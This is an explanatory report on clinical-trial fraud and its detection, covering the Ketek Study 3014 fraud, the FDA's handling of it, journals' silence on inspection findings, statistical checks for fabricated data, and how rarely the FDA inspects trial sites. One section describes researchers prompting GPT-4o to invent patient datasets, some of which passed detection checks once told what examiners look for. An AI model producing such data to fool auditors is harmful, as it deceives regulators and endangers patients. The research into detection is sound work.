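Study 3014 was a safety trial of this kind. In 2001 the FDA was considering Ketek (telithromycin), an antibiotic made by Aventis, and asked for a large study because it was worried that the drug might damage the liver. Aventis compared Ketek with an older antibiotic, Augmentin, in more than 24,000 people with bronchitis, sinusitis or pneumonia. It enrolled them at 1,824 sites in less than four months.

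The study was meant to be large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting any side effect that affected at least one patient in 4,000. About 12,000 people taking Ketek would have three such cases on average, and the chance of seeing none is about 5 per cent. If doctors failed to report half the cases, the chance of seeing none would rise to about 22 per cent. In August 2002 an FDA reviewer noticed that about 23 per cent of the study's patients had reported side effects, compared with about 50 per cent in earlier Ketek trials.

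Anne Kirkman-Campbell, who practised alone in Gadsden, Alabama, had never run an FDA-regulated trial before. She enrolled 407 patients, more than any other doctor in the study, although the protocol recommended a maximum of 50. Her patients amounted to about 1 per cent of the adults in Gadsden. Another site there enrolled 12. She enrolled each patient by calling an automated phone line, and each call triggered a payment of $400, which came to $162,800 for all 407.

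Aventis had hired PPD, a CRO, to monitor the sites. Monitors compare patients' charts with the forms sent to the sponsor, check consent and drug supplies, and report their findings to the sponsor. They often check only a sample of patients, which in this trial was meant to be a quarter. Under American law, a sponsor that discovers a doctor breaking the rules must promptly get the doctor to comply, or end the doctor's participation and tell the FDA.

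The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2007) to the company gives the dates of the visits. PPD first visited on 29 November 2001, when Kirkman-Campbell had 65 patients, and noticed that her study coordinator was filling in the dates on consent forms. An Aventis auditor visited in mid-January and found she had 327 patients. PPD did not return until 18 February, nearly three weeks after the last patient joined the trial. By 4 March the two companies had checked the records of only 49 of her patients, or 12 per cent.

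*Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008), from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, records the testimony of Ann Marie Cisneros, a PPD monitor on the February visit. She testified that every consent form she and her colleagues reviewed had a discrepancy. No patient had dropped out, which is unusual in so large a group. Kirkman-Campbell had enrolled her entire staff, and had enrolled patients on days when her office was closed.

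### How Aventis discounted the signs

PPD and Aventis discussed the site by telephone on 4 March 2002. Over the following months, Aventis accepted an answer to each of the main warnings.

| What the monitors reported | The answer | The problem with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blood results looked as if they came from one sample | Another large site had similarly uniform results | That site might have had the same problem |
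| On many days, 10 to 15 or more patients joined within seconds or a minute of each other | The site had run out of the drug, so patients came back the next morning and joined together | The protocol required patients to join and receive the drug on the same day |
| The signature on patient 249's consent form did not match the chart | Nobody had tried to make the signatures look alike, so it was not a forgery | The FDA could not establish that the auditors were qualified to judge |
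| The first 360 patients had no reported side effects | Monitors retrained the staff | All the patients had already joined |

Douglas Loveland, an FDA criminal investigator, told the hearing that he could not prove Aventis's guilt beyond reasonable doubt because it could answer each allegation individually. The answers are much less convincing together. Suppose each of these four signs would appear at one in five careless but honest sites. If the signs were independent, only one such site in 625 would show all four. Carelessness can cause several signs at once, so the true proportion would be higher, but Aventis never seems to have considered the signs together.

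The statistical work was especially weak. An Aventis statistician meant to calculate the odds of such similar blood results arising by chance, but could not decide how close two results had to be to count as similar. He instead compared Kirkman-Campbell's site with the next two largest. Results there varied less within each day than he expected, but so did those at one of the other sites, and he concluded that a systematic pattern was unlikely. But both sites might have been splitting one person's blood between several patients. He also looked for the round numbers that people tend to choose when they invent birth dates, and found no sign of them. This test could not have caught Kirkman-Campbell, because she had used the files of real patients.

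Aventis dealt with many of the other problems through "memos to file", notes explaining a departure from the rules, and the site accumulated more than 125 of them. An Aventis manager conceded to the FDA that the memos had little value as training because most were written after the patients had finished.

Nobody else stepped in. PPD's chief executive said its contract gave it no authority to remove a doctor from the trial or report one to the FDA. An outside tester of AI models that could report only to the developer would be in the same position. Cisneros phoned Copernicus, the company that served as the trial's ethics committee, but the employee who wrote down the call did not pass it on. Copernicus later received 83 memos about the site and did not review them, because its policy at the time was not to review protocol violations.

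Paul Chew, an executive of the merged company Sanofi-Aventis, told the hearing that Aventis had investigated in good faith but could not confirm fraud. He said the FDA's agents could question patients, many of whom turned out not to have known that they were in a trial. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that Aventis knew of the fraud, but the company didn't need proof to leave out data it couldn't trust. In June 2002 it told the FDA that it was excluding two small sites because it could not confirm their data. A month later it submitted the study with Kirkman-Campbell's 407 patients included.

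A small migraine trial that Kirkman-Campbell was also running for GlaxoSmithKline suggests that a sponsor's audit can miss fraud completely. Cisneros warned a contact at the company and understood that auditors then visited the site and found nothing wrong. Robert West, the FDA agent on the Ketek case, read three or four of the migraine records and concluded that they were fraudulent. He had the advantage of knowing whom to ask, because Kirkman-Campbell had enrolled the same drug company sales representatives in both trials. They told him that they had no migraine symptoms and had taken part because she asked them to.

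### What the FDA told its advisers

An FDA inspector visited Kirkman-Campbell from 15 to 24 October 2002 because her site was the largest. She had enrolled people who came to her clinic to lose weight, and her records showed patients finishing tablets that they said they had never received. According to the FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceedings and Opportunity to Explain* (2006), criminal investigators then gathered evidence that more than 200 of the 407 patients had not taken part and that one, patient 26, did not exist. She pleaded guilty to mail fraud, and a judge sentenced her to 57 months in prison and ordered her to pay Aventis about $926,000.

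The FDA made poor use of the finding. Senator Charles Grassley described the events in a December 2006 letter to the agency. Criminal investigators alerted the staff reviewing Ketek in mid-November 2002, and the reviewers decided to remove Kirkman-Campbell's data. By 8 January 2003, when an advisory committee of outside experts was due to vote on the drug, inspectors had found similar problems at the second-largest site. The doctor at the third-largest site had been on probation during the trial for poor record-keeping. The 72 sites that had each enrolled more than 50 patients accounted for 6,459 patients, about a quarter of the trial.

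Six days before the meeting, the leader of the review team asked how much to tell the committee. The office director replied that spending time on these issues would probably not be productive. The committee saw results that still included all 407 patients and voted 11 to 1 for Ketek in pneumonia and sinusitis and 8 to 4 in bronchitis. Grassley's staff wrote to the members in 2006, and seven replied. Five had not known about the problems until that year, and two said they would have voted differently. If both had voted for the drug in bronchitis, switching their votes would have made it a 6 to 6 tie.

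FDA managers said they could not discuss an open criminal investigation, and some officials said there was no time to reanalyse the study. A former head of the inspection division argued that releasing unverified findings would have violated due process. These are good reasons for not accusing Kirkman-Campbell in public, but they do not justify presenting her data as sound, since the FDA could have postponed the meeting. Several officials said the meeting was scheduled around the legal deadline for reviewing the drug.

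In March 2004 the FDA's inspection division concluded that Study 3014 involved "multiple instances of fraud" and that it could not vouch for the data from any site, according to *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, from Senator Grassley's office. Inspectors had judged the data unreliable at four of the eight sites they visited. A week after that conclusion, the FDA approved Ketek without counting the study. It had asked for more reports of side effects from countries where the drug was already on sale, but doctors report only a fraction of the side effects they see. In January 2006 a medical journal described three patients with liver damage after taking Ketek. By early 2008 the approved uses no longer included sinusitis or bronchitis.

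It also helped Aventis that the FDA had noticed the problem and discarded the study. Federal prosecutors in New Jersey declined to charge the company because they thought a conviction was highly unlikely when the FDA had not relied on the data and had approved the drug anyway. The penalties for individuals have been much harsher. In 2020 a judge sentenced Sami Anwar, a business owner in Washington state, to more than 28 years for falsifying trials, according to the DEA's *Richland business owner sentenced to more than 28 years* (2020). The Report on Research Compliance (2022) describes a Miami clinic that received $455,214 for 107 patients, more than ten times Kirkman-Campbell's rate per patient. Its head was sentenced to 63 months in prison. At another Miami clinic, a jury convicted one of two defendants of lying to an FDA investigator as well as of fraud (Justice Department's *Miami Medical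 Clinic Owner and Pharmacist Convicted for Clinical Trial Fraud Scheme*).

### What journals told their readers

The FDA does not systematically tell scientists what its inspectors find. Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, wanted to know how often the findings reached medical journals. He and his students read inspection documents from 1998 to 2013 and looked for published trials in which a site had received the FDA's worst grade, OAI. The FDA had blacked out many of the names. They identified some by comparing the documents with trial databases and searching online, as he explained in Slate (2015), but they failed in about 500 cases.

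Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified 57 published trials. Many had more than one kind of violation. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Study finds lax clinical practices uncovered by FDA* (2015) gives the breakdown:

| Violation | Trials | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from the protocol | 42 | 74% |
| Inadequate or inaccurate records | 35 | 61% |
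| Problems with patient safety, oversight or consent | 30 | 53% |
| False information | 22 | 39% |
| Problems reporting side effects | 14 | 25% |
| Other | 20 | 35% |

These trials produced 78 articles, of which only three mentioned the problems. Seife found no retraction, correction or other notice for the rest.

The 75 articles may still have reached the right conclusions. Most of the trials had no recorded falsification, and a missing signature at one hospital need not change a trial's result. But readers of the articles could not tell which trials had a harmless problem and which had a serious one. The study can't show how common the problem is, because Seife could not identify most of the trials and looked only at those where a site received the worst grade. Inspectors gave that grade to about 2 per cent of the 644 sites they visited in fiscal 2013, according to The Hospitalist.

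One of the serious cases was RECORD 4, a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, in which inspectors found irregularities at eight of 16 sites. *The Lancet* published an article on the trial in 2009. The French journal *Prescrire* found that six systematic reviews and 86 other articles had cited that article by June 2015.

### Does one bad site matter?

Sponsors often argue that one bad site rarely changes the result of a large trial. ARISTOTLE is a good test of this argument. The trial compared apixaban, a blood thinner sold as Eliquis by Pfizer and Bristol-Myers Squibb, with the older drug warfarin. Its 18,201 patients had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The FDA found evidence that somebody had altered patient records at a site in China, and seven articles used the trial's data.

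In 2019, Garmendia and colleagues published a study that looked for those articles in meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials. Emery (2019) reports in *Tainted Research Repeatedly Re-Used to Assess Drug Effectiveness* that they found 22 meta-analyses that used at least one of the seven articles. Smith reports that when they removed ARISTOTLE and recalculated, the conclusions changed nearly half the time. The two companies replied that the false data came from one site and did not affect the trial's integrity.

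The two sides were arguing about different calculations. Garmendia and colleagues removed the entire trial, including at least 17,358 patients at sites that were not in question. Removing a large trial with sound data would also change many conclusions, because the remaining trials would be too small to settle them. The result shows how heavily the meta-analyses relied on ARISTOTLE, but it is weak evidence of how much the altered records had distorted them.

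Other researchers who had included ARISTOTLE in a comparison of blood thinners removed only the suspect data. Leaving out the one site made almost no difference, while leaving out 24 sites, or every site in China, made apixaban look slightly less effective. This supports the companies on the trial's main result, a reduction of about 21 per cent in strokes and similar blockages.

The finding on deaths was much more fragile. The trial's 2011 report gave a reduction of 11 per cent, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 20 per cent and a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05. There were about 1,270 deaths, and by a rough calculation, one or two more among the patients on apixaban would have pushed the p-value over the limit. Data from a single site could therefore determine whether the companies could claim that apixaban saves lives, even if they barely changed the estimate.

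The companies' argument also depends on inspectors having found every bad site, but inspectors visit only a few. In the Ketek trial, half the inspected sites had unreliable data. The companies also said the falsification happened after the study report was complete. If so, the published figures came from the unaltered records, but inspectors could no longer use the altered records to check them.

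Four years after his study, Seife told Reuters Health, in a report carried by The Rheumatologist, that he knew of no journal that had retracted one of the articles or warned its readers. Retracting ARISTOTLE because of one site would have discarded a great deal of good evidence. A short correction giving the results with and without the Chinese sites would have shown doctors that, without them, the benefit for strokes remained and the benefit for deaths was borderline.

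## Finding fabricated data by statistics

A forger can make every document at a site agree, but it is harder to invent numbers that vary the way real measurements do. Real readings differ between patients, and each patient's readings change from week to week. People who make up readings tend to keep them too close to what they think is normal, and people who copy readings repeat patterns that should occur only once. A sponsor or regulator with the full dataset can look for both signs at every site without a visit, while inspectors have time for only two or three sites.

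Some signs of fabrication need almost no calculation. The FDA (2024) told Mid-Link, one of the Chinese testing firms whose studies it now rejects, that it was improbable for several animals in one study to have gained exactly 0.5 gram between weighings. Unusual patterns in last digits take a little more work to detect. The last digit of a reading from an automatic blood-pressure cuff is close to random, so about ten readings in 100 should end in 7. Some digit would appear 25 or more times in only about one in 8,000 sets of 100 genuine readings. A nurse who reads a dial by eye will record too many zeros even without fraud, so the analyst has to know how the site took the readings.

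### Two volunteers, one curve

Bioequivalence studies suit this kind of check because each volunteer takes both the generic and the brand-name drug, producing two curves of drug concentration over time.

*Detection of data manipulation in bioequivalence trials* (Fuglsang, 2021) describes how a laboratory can make a failing study pass. The laboratory measures the first volunteers' samples. If the study looks likely to fail, it measures the same blood again under the numbers of later volunteers, with the generic and the brand-name drug swapped, or it dilutes some of the samples. If the generic's peak blood concentration is 1.25 times the brand-name drug's in the first half of the volunteers, swapping the labels gives 1/1.25, or 0.80, in the second half. The average is then close to 1 and the study passes. The official tests for bioequivalence cannot detect this.

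An analyst can, because the scheme leaves pairs of volunteers with almost the same curve. To decide what counts as almost the same, the FDA borrowed a rule from the laboratories. They routinely measure some samples twice to check their method, and they generally accept a repeat within 20 per cent of the original. If two volunteers' curves are within 20 per cent of each other at most points, they are as alike as two measurements of one person's blood. Here are invented figures for three volunteers, in nanograms per millilitre, with each difference as a percentage of the average of the two values:

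| Hours after dose | Volunteer 5 | Volunteer 47 | Difference, 5 and 47 | Volunteer 12 | Difference, 5 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 44 | 10% | 71 | 56% |
| 2 | 118 | 112 | 5% | 95 | 22% |
| 4 | 86 | 90 | 5% | 61 | 34% |
| 8 | 37 | 35 | 6% | 22 | 51% |
| 12 | 15 | 19 | 24% | 6 | 86% |

Volunteers 5 and 47 agree at four of the five points. They differ by 24 per cent at the last point, but both values there are so low that a gap of four nanograms is a large percentage. Volunteers 5 and 12 do not agree at any point, which is normal for two different people.

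Diluting samples would get around the 20 per cent rule. If the laboratory had diluted all of volunteer 5's samples to 70 per cent of their strength and reported the results as volunteer 47's, the two curves would differ by about 35 per cent at every point. But the second curve would be exactly 0.7 times the first, so an analyst could detect the dilution by checking whether the two curves rise and fall in proportion.

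One match still proves little, because there are so many pairs to compare. A study with 72 volunteers has 2,556 possible pairs, and if one honest pair in 1,000 matched by luck, the analyst would expect to find two or three. In *Analytical Data Integrity*, a set of training slides with made-up data, the FDA inspector Kara Scheibner says that one matching pair could be a coincidence but treats 18 as something the laboratory has to explain.

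The FDA has a program called DABERS for spotting such anomalies, and European analysts have published others. Schütz (2024), in *Data Manipulation in Bioequivalence*, describes one that compares every curve with every other and plots each volunteer's ratio of generic to brand-name drug in the order the laboratory analysed the samples. It also recalculates the result after each added volunteer, so an analyst can see where a failing study started moving towards a pass. None of these programs has an agreed cut-off. Schütz asks "How similar is similar?" and notes that the assessment is subjective. He also warns that volunteers dosed in separate groups can give different results by chance. Fuglsang, Dogra and Sharma (2024), in *Evaluation of Incurred Subject Period Re-analysis (ISPR)*, point out that no formal test for duplicate curves exists, even though companies have lost hundreds of marketing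 authorisations because of duplicates.

Ren explains that the FDA partly makes up for the missing cut-off by looking at other laboratories' studies of the same drug. If the drug itself produced matching curves or two distinct groups of people, other laboratories should see them too. Reviewers also found studies that passed at a suspect laboratory with few volunteers, while studies of the same drug failed elsewhere with more. Normally a larger study has a better chance of passing if the two products are equivalent.

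### Panexcell and Synchron

FDA inspectors visited two Indian CROs, Panexcell in Navi Mumbai and Synchron in Ahmedabad, from 18 to 22 November 2019. At each firm they asked the staff to split one study in two and calculate the results for each part. The ratios below come from the letters that the FDA sent to the firms in September 2021:

| Study and volunteers | Peak ratio | Total exposure ratio | Passes? |
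|---|---|---|---|
| Synchron, 1 to 41 | 1.36 | 1.23 | No |
| Synchron, 42 to 72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | No |
| Synchron, all 72 | 1.04 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Panexcell, 1 to 12 | 0.71 | 0.85 | No |
| Panexcell, 13 to 24 | 1.42 | 1.27 | No |
| Panexcell, all 24 | 1.01 | 1.04 | Yes |

Swapped labels fit the peaks very well. For Synchron, 1/1.36 is 0.74, exactly the ratio in the second group, and for Panexcell, 1/0.71 is 1.41. They fit total exposure less well (0.81 against 0.75 at Synchron), so swapping every sample can't fully explain the data.

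Synchron's study also contained 16 pairs of volunteers with nearly identical curves. Each pair had one volunteer from the first 41 and one from the last 31. About half of all possible pairs include one volunteer from each group, so 16 random pairs would all do so about once in 70,000 times. Reusing the first group's blood for the second would produce this pattern.

Synchron blamed the drug, which it said varied a lot within the same person. The FDA answered that high variability would be spread over the whole study and would make matching curves less likely. Synchron also cited four of its other studies with the same shift between groups as evidence that the shift could occur naturally. This made the FDA more suspicious, especially because studies of the same drugs at other firms did not show the shift.

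The inspectors had also found a notebook that listed 14 of the 16 pairs. Synchron said the employee in charge of the freezers had used it to keep track of pre-dose samples that needed a second measurement. But 66 volunteers had such samples, and the page listed 28 numbers. For 13 of those 28, the employee had not taken the samples out of the freezer. The FDA agreed that Synchron's official records were complete, so an inspector who only compared documents might have found nothing wrong.

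Panexcell had no such notebook, and the FDA did not issue it a Form 483. The company said it was small and might have missed unintentional errors, although its own investigations had found none. It also recalculated a second study that had matching curves, leaving out the suspect volunteers, and showed that the study would still pass. The FDA rejected this because leaving out the doubtful curves does not explain where they came from or why anyone should trust the rest. By then the agency had found similar anomalies in eleven more Panexcell studies and six more at Synchron.

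On 16 September 2021 the FDA announced that it would not accept any study from either firm. Companies that had relied on these studies had to repeat them elsewhere, and their generics lost the rating that lets pharmacists substitute them for brand-name drugs. The decision affected more than 100 applications, and possibly 200, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating*.

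Tampal (2023), in *Impact Assessment of FDA's Data Integrity Notifications to Sponsors*, called the action a "pivot" because it rested mainly on reviewers' analysis of the data and covered everything the firms had ever submitted. Some companies objected that earlier inspections and their own audits had found nothing. Tampal, an FDA official, replied that past inspections give little reassurance when people manipulate data deliberately. Other companies offered to have the stored blood retested at another laboratory, but the agency couldn't be sure whose blood was in the tubes.

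The FDA found no safety problems or drug shortages as a result, but companies withdrew a substantial number of applications, some for business reasons and some because the product turned out not to be equivalent. Tampal doesn't give the number in each group, but the second group suggests the false data had hidden real differences between drugs.

### Comparing the sites of one trial

In a large trial, central statistical monitoring can check each site's data against the other sites' data, comparing averages, variation, missing values, side effects, digits and dates. A site where no patient reports a headache, or where patients often visit on Sundays, will stand out. In the Ketek trial, Aventis' statistician compared the suspect site with only the next two largest, one of which looked just as odd. If he or she had compared it with all 1,824 sites, its odd data would have been harder to explain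 away.

de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, tested the method on a stroke-prevention trial that ran from 1989 to 1995 and had a known fraud. One of its 60 centres had enrolled 438 patients, most of them real people with the disease who never received the trial drugs. The analysts didn't know which centre it was. Their software ran 838 statistical tests on each centre, allowed for ordinary differences between centres and combined the results into a single score. A score of 1.3 means that chance would produce data this unusual once in 20 times, and each further point makes that ten times less likely.

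Five centres scored above 1.3, and the fraudulent one came second with 4.14. Its staff had reported no minor side effects, and its patients' blood pressure and laboratory results varied far too little. The highest-scoring centre was innocent, but its patients were older and sicker than those at other centres. A cut-off of one in 20 would normally give about three false alarms among the 59 centres other than the fraudulent one, and the software produced four.

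The analysts then repeated the test with less and less data to see how early they could have caught the fraud. The centre crossed the cut-off in May 1991, when 205 of its 438 patients had joined. The trial team didn't begin a detailed statistical check until June 1992 and excluded the centre a year after that. A warning in 1991 could have prevented much of the fraud, although the software ranked the centre only fourth then. The test also used a cleaned database, which made detection easier than it would have been during the trial. Several of the researchers worked for CluePoints, which makes the software.

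We can't tell from one fraudulent centre how often the method catches fraud. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, a review of such tools, describes another test, in which van den Bor and colleagues ran an algorithm on data known to include fabrication. With some settings, the algorithm flagged the fraudulent centre every time and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the others, and the median false alarm rate stayed below 10 per cent throughout. But researchers who already know which centre is fraudulent can choose settings that flag it.

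Even the best of these results would lead a regulator to suspect many honest sites. Suppose one site in 100 invents data, and the software flags all of those sites and 2 per cent of the honest ones. Among 1,000 sites, it would flag ten dishonest sites and about 20 honest ones.

The method also needs enough honest sites for comparison. de Viron and colleagues recommend at least five sites, and warn that the software may miss a problem that affects more than a fifth of the data, because the problem then starts to look normal. A frontier developer that runs all its own evaluations resembles a trial with one site, so an outsider would have to compare its results with something else, such as the computing time used by the claimed tests.

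### Carlisle's test of baseline tables

Journal editors and readers often have only the published article, without patient-level data. John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist, developed a test that needs only the baseline table, which lists the average age, weight and other characteristics of each group before treatment. If the trial assigned patients at random, chance alone explains any differences between the groups, so across several variables some differences should be small and others larger. Groups that match too closely or differ too much suggest that somebody invented the figures or that the random assignment went wrong.

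Carlisle applied the test to 5,087 trials. It flagged about 1.6 per cent of the unretracted trials, or roughly 80, as having highly improbable tables, according to Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. When Carlisle grouped the results by author, the test also picked out Joachim Boldt, Yoshitaka Fujii and Scott Reuben, who had all already had many papers retracted. This shows that the test responds to real fabrication, but not how many of the roughly 80 flagged, unretracted trials contained any.

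Rounding can produce a false alarm. Suppose each group has 20 patients, their ages have a standard deviation of ten years, and the article gives average ages in whole years. The two printed averages will be identical in about one honest trial in eight. A calculation that treats the printed averages as exact will find a perfect match, which should almost never happen. Simulations can correct for this if the analyst knows the rounding method.

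Correlated variables are harder to deal with. If one group contains taller people, its members will probably also be heavier and have larger lungs. Suppose the differences in height, weight and lung capacity each have a 1 in 20 probability of arising by chance. Multiplying the three gives 1 in 8,000, but if the three always moved together, the right answer would still be 1 in 20. Trial articles rarely report how closely these variables are related. Many trials also deliberately balance their groups by age or sex, which makes the groups more similar than chance would, even without fraud.

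Some newer tests look at the results instead of the baseline, but they can wrongly flag honest trials if the drug works much better in some patients than in others. *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials* simulated honest diabetes trials and flagged those in which the variance of results differed unusually between the two groups. With 250 patients in each group and a drug that did nothing, the test flagged under 1 per cent of trials. When the drug had a very large effect in half of the patients but not the rest, it flagged 18.5 per cent, because such a drug makes the treated patients' results vary more.

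Patient-level data allow much stronger checks. Mo and colleagues report that editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined such data for 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020 and judged that 44 per cent contained false data and 26 per cent contained fabricated data. These manuscripts all went to one journal, so the figures are weak evidence about the trials that companies submit to regulators, but they suggest that a published table can hide serious problems in the patient data.

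### Data made by language models

Most of these tests rely on people being bad at imitating chance, but software is better at it. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to invent patient data for three fictional eye studies. They ran 304 checks on the 12 resulting datasets, and 103 of the checks (33.9 per cent) found signs of fabrication. Names didn't match the patients' sex, first visits fell on weekends, ages were wrong and some last digits came up too often. Variables that rise and fall together in real patients were almost unrelated.

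The researchers then wrote detailed instructions for avoiding these mistakes and had a customised version of the model produce 12 more datasets. The share of failed checks fell to 4.6 per cent, and four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic. The instructions described what the examiners would look for. A real forger might not know this exactly, but most of these tests are public. The model dates from 2024, and current ones are far more capable.

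A forger who has real summary statistics can do even better. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, gave three models the summary statistics of 1,000 real hip-fracture patients and had each generate 1,000 records. One model's figures differed from the real ones by an average of only 0.027 standard deviations. But averages are easy to match, and a dataset can match them even when the relationships between its variables are wrong.

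Detection software is improving too, but it works best on crude forgeries. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), a detector for invented tables of results in scientific papers, was more accurate on tables generated by a simple prompt than on those generated by a system built to write whole papers. Mo and colleagues expect detection and evasion to keep developing together, and Schütz calls the contest with dishonest laboratories an "arms race".

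Trial regulators have some protection against fabricated data that journals lack. An AI model can generate plausible data for 400 patients in a few minutes, but it can't produce their blood samples or 400 people who could tell an inspector whether they took part. A convincing dataset would probably fool a journal that asks for nothing else. To fool a regulator, a clinic would also have to forge the records of outside laboratories, pharmacies and couriers, or hope that nobody checked them.

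### From a flag to proof

A statistical flag shows inspectors where to look, but the same anomaly can come from a forger, a careless technician or an unusual group of patients. *Enhancing Data Quality in Clinical Trials*, which tested another site-monitoring tool, describes a patient whose weight suddenly dropped and then returned to its previous level, probably because of a typing error. In a laboratory, matching curves might mean that someone accidentally switched two tubes. In the slides, Scheibner therefore tells inspectors to look for documents that explain the anomaly or show an intent to alter the results.

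Physical evidence can settle some cases. The FDA suspected that a CRO had manipulated the later part of a study of generic rivaroxaban, a blood thinner. Its inspectors collected 2,392 stored plasma samples, and its own laboratory measured them again. According to *Reanalysis of Plasma Samples Collected from a CRO* (2025), comparing the two sets of measurements suggested that the CRO had changed the volume of plasma it used, probably to lower the generic's apparent peak concentration. Using half the usual volume roughly halves the measured concentration but leaves the remaining plasma in the tube unchanged. This check would not have worked if the CRO had put the wrong person's blood in the tube to begin with.

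A regulator needs less proof to reject data than a criminal court needs to convict someone. The FDA rejected Panexcell's data without showing who had tampered with the samples or how, because the firm had to show that its data were reliable and failed to. In the stroke trial, investigators tested blood from the suspect centre and found drug levels that did not fit the prescribed doses. Later protein tests showed that every sample was a mixture of blood from a few people. A court eventually convicted the doctor.

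## How many trial sites are inspected and what inspectors find

Inspectors can collect stored blood or talk to patients only if they go to the site, and the usual estimate is that the FDA visits about 1 per cent of sites. That figure comes from *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), a report by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA.

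### Where the 1 per cent comes from

The FDA had no list of the trials under way, so the office estimated the number of sites. In fiscal 2000 to 2005 the FDA received 15,268 applications to begin testing a drug or device in people. The office took a random sample of trials from a public registry, and the 107 it could use had 23 sites on average. Multiplying 15,268 by 23 gives about 350,000 sites. The FDA made 2,856 site visits in those six years, equal to just under 1 per cent of that total.

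This figure is rough because the sample was small. The true average could have been anywhere from 15 to 31 sites per trial, which would put the share inspected between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent. Sponsors had to register only trials for serious or life-threatening diseases, which may have more sites than most. Inspectors usually arrived two or three years after a trial ended, so many of the trials they visited had begun before the ones in the estimate. CenterWatch's *HHS Report Criticizes FDA's Human Subject Protection Efforts* (2007) noted that others thought there were far fewer than 350,000 sites. But even with half as many sites, the FDA would have visited fewer than 2 per cent.

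Three years later the HHS Office of Inspector General produced a better figure by counting sites and inspections for the same trials. *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010) covers the 193 trials with complete records for drugs and biological products that the FDA approved in fiscal 2008. Those trials had 11,944 sites. The FDA had inspected 102 of the 5,459 American sites (1.9 per cent) and 45 of the 6,485 foreign ones (0.7 per cent). The count covers a single year and only approved products, so it leaves out any application that failed because of an inspection.

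Inspectors visited 20 of the 72 countries with trial sites. The other 52 had about a fifth of the patients. Peru had the fourth-largest enrolment, 13,628 people, but no inspections. Sidney Wolfe of the advocacy group Public Citizen warned that the data behind approvals "may well be flawed", according to Psychiatric News' *Investigation Finds Little Oversight of Foreign Clinical Trial Sites*. The inspection counts can't confirm this because they don't measure data quality. FDA officials later told GAO that they prefer American sites partly because results there show how a drug works alongside the other care American patients receive.

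### Fewer visits and fewer inspectors

GAO found that inspections of clinical research on drugs peaked in fiscal 2017. By fiscal 2022 they had fallen by 45 per cent to 537, according to Government Executive's *FDA clinical inspections are plummeting due to staffing issues*. Most of the fall came after fiscal 2019, when there were 891. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the FDA suspended all inspections it did not consider critical. The agency said the number of marketing applications had not changed.

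The FDA blamed the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors. It had 108 research inspectors in fiscal 2018 and 86 in fiscal 2022. Heavy hiring raised the number to 102 the next year, but officials told GAO that they needed about 220. From fiscal 2018 through 2023, 73 inspectors left, 21 of them to retire. Inspectors complained about pay and about travel, which takes up half their working time. Some of their colleagues had left for better-paid jobs in the industry they used to inspect.

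The shortage of inspectors explains only part of the drop in inspections. Between fiscal 2019 and 2022 the number of inspectors fell by 14 per cent, while inspections fell by 40 per cent. Some of the difference arose because the FDA did not resume ordinary foreign inspections until March 2022, but inexperience probably accounts for more. A new inspector can need up to a year before handling a simple American inspection alone, and two or three years before handling a foreign one. Experienced inspectors also have to spend time training new ones.

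From fiscal 2018 to July 2023, about 30 per cent of inspections of clinical investigators ran past the date the FDA's drug centre had requested, and inspectors never completed about 6 per cent of their research assignments. When the FDA is short of staff, it puts the inspections that support marketing applications first, because it has promised the industry that it will review those applications on time. Inspections of ethics committees have to wait, and in fiscal 2022 the drug centre graded only seven.

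The number of inspections has since partly recovered, though it is still well below the 2017 peak. The FDA graded 1,076 research inspections in fiscal 2024, and Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends* put the total for fiscal 2025 above 1,000 before the count was complete. These totals include medical devices, vaccines, animal laboratories and companies' reporting of side effects, which GAO left out, so comparing them with GAO's count for fiscal 2022 overstates the recovery. For the kinds of inspection that GAO counted, the FDA's own figures rose from 417 in fiscal 2022 to 663 in fiscal 2024. The FDA's 417 is lower than GAO's 537 because the FDA counts an inspection in the year it settles the grade, which can be long after the visit.

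### How far a few visits reach

The FDA's coverage is better than the share of sites inspected suggests. An application for a new drug usually gets some inspections, and reviewers generally choose three to five clinical investigators for each application. The HHS Office of Inspector General counted 147 inspections for the 121 applications it could analyse, although the FDA was nine times more likely to inspect for a new product than for a new use of an existing one.

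Reviewers also choose large sites on purpose. In a trial with three sites of 100 patients each and 97 sites of ten each, inspecting the three large ones covers 3 per cent of the sites but 24 per cent of the patients. The site that spoiled the Ketek trial was inspected because it was the largest.

Small samples are still poor at finding a few bad sites. Pfizer and BioNTech tested their COVID-19 vaccine in a trial of about 44,000 people at 153 sites, and the FDA inspected nine of the sites before it fully approved the vaccine in August 2021. Suppose three of the 153 sites had bad data and the FDA picked nine at random. The chance of visiting at least one bad site would be 1 − (144 × 143 × 142) / (153 × 152 × 151), or about 17 per cent. The FDA would have to visit 32 sites for an even chance and 96 for a 95 per cent chance. Inspectors also have to recognise the problem. If they did so at half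 the bad sites they visited, the chance of catching anything with nine visits would fall from 17 to about 9 per cent.

The FDA uses risk scores, not random selection, to choose which sites to inspect. If the scores made each bad site three times as likely to be chosen as a good one, the chance of inspecting a bad site would rise from 17 to about 42 per cent. But a site with tidy invented data might get a low score.

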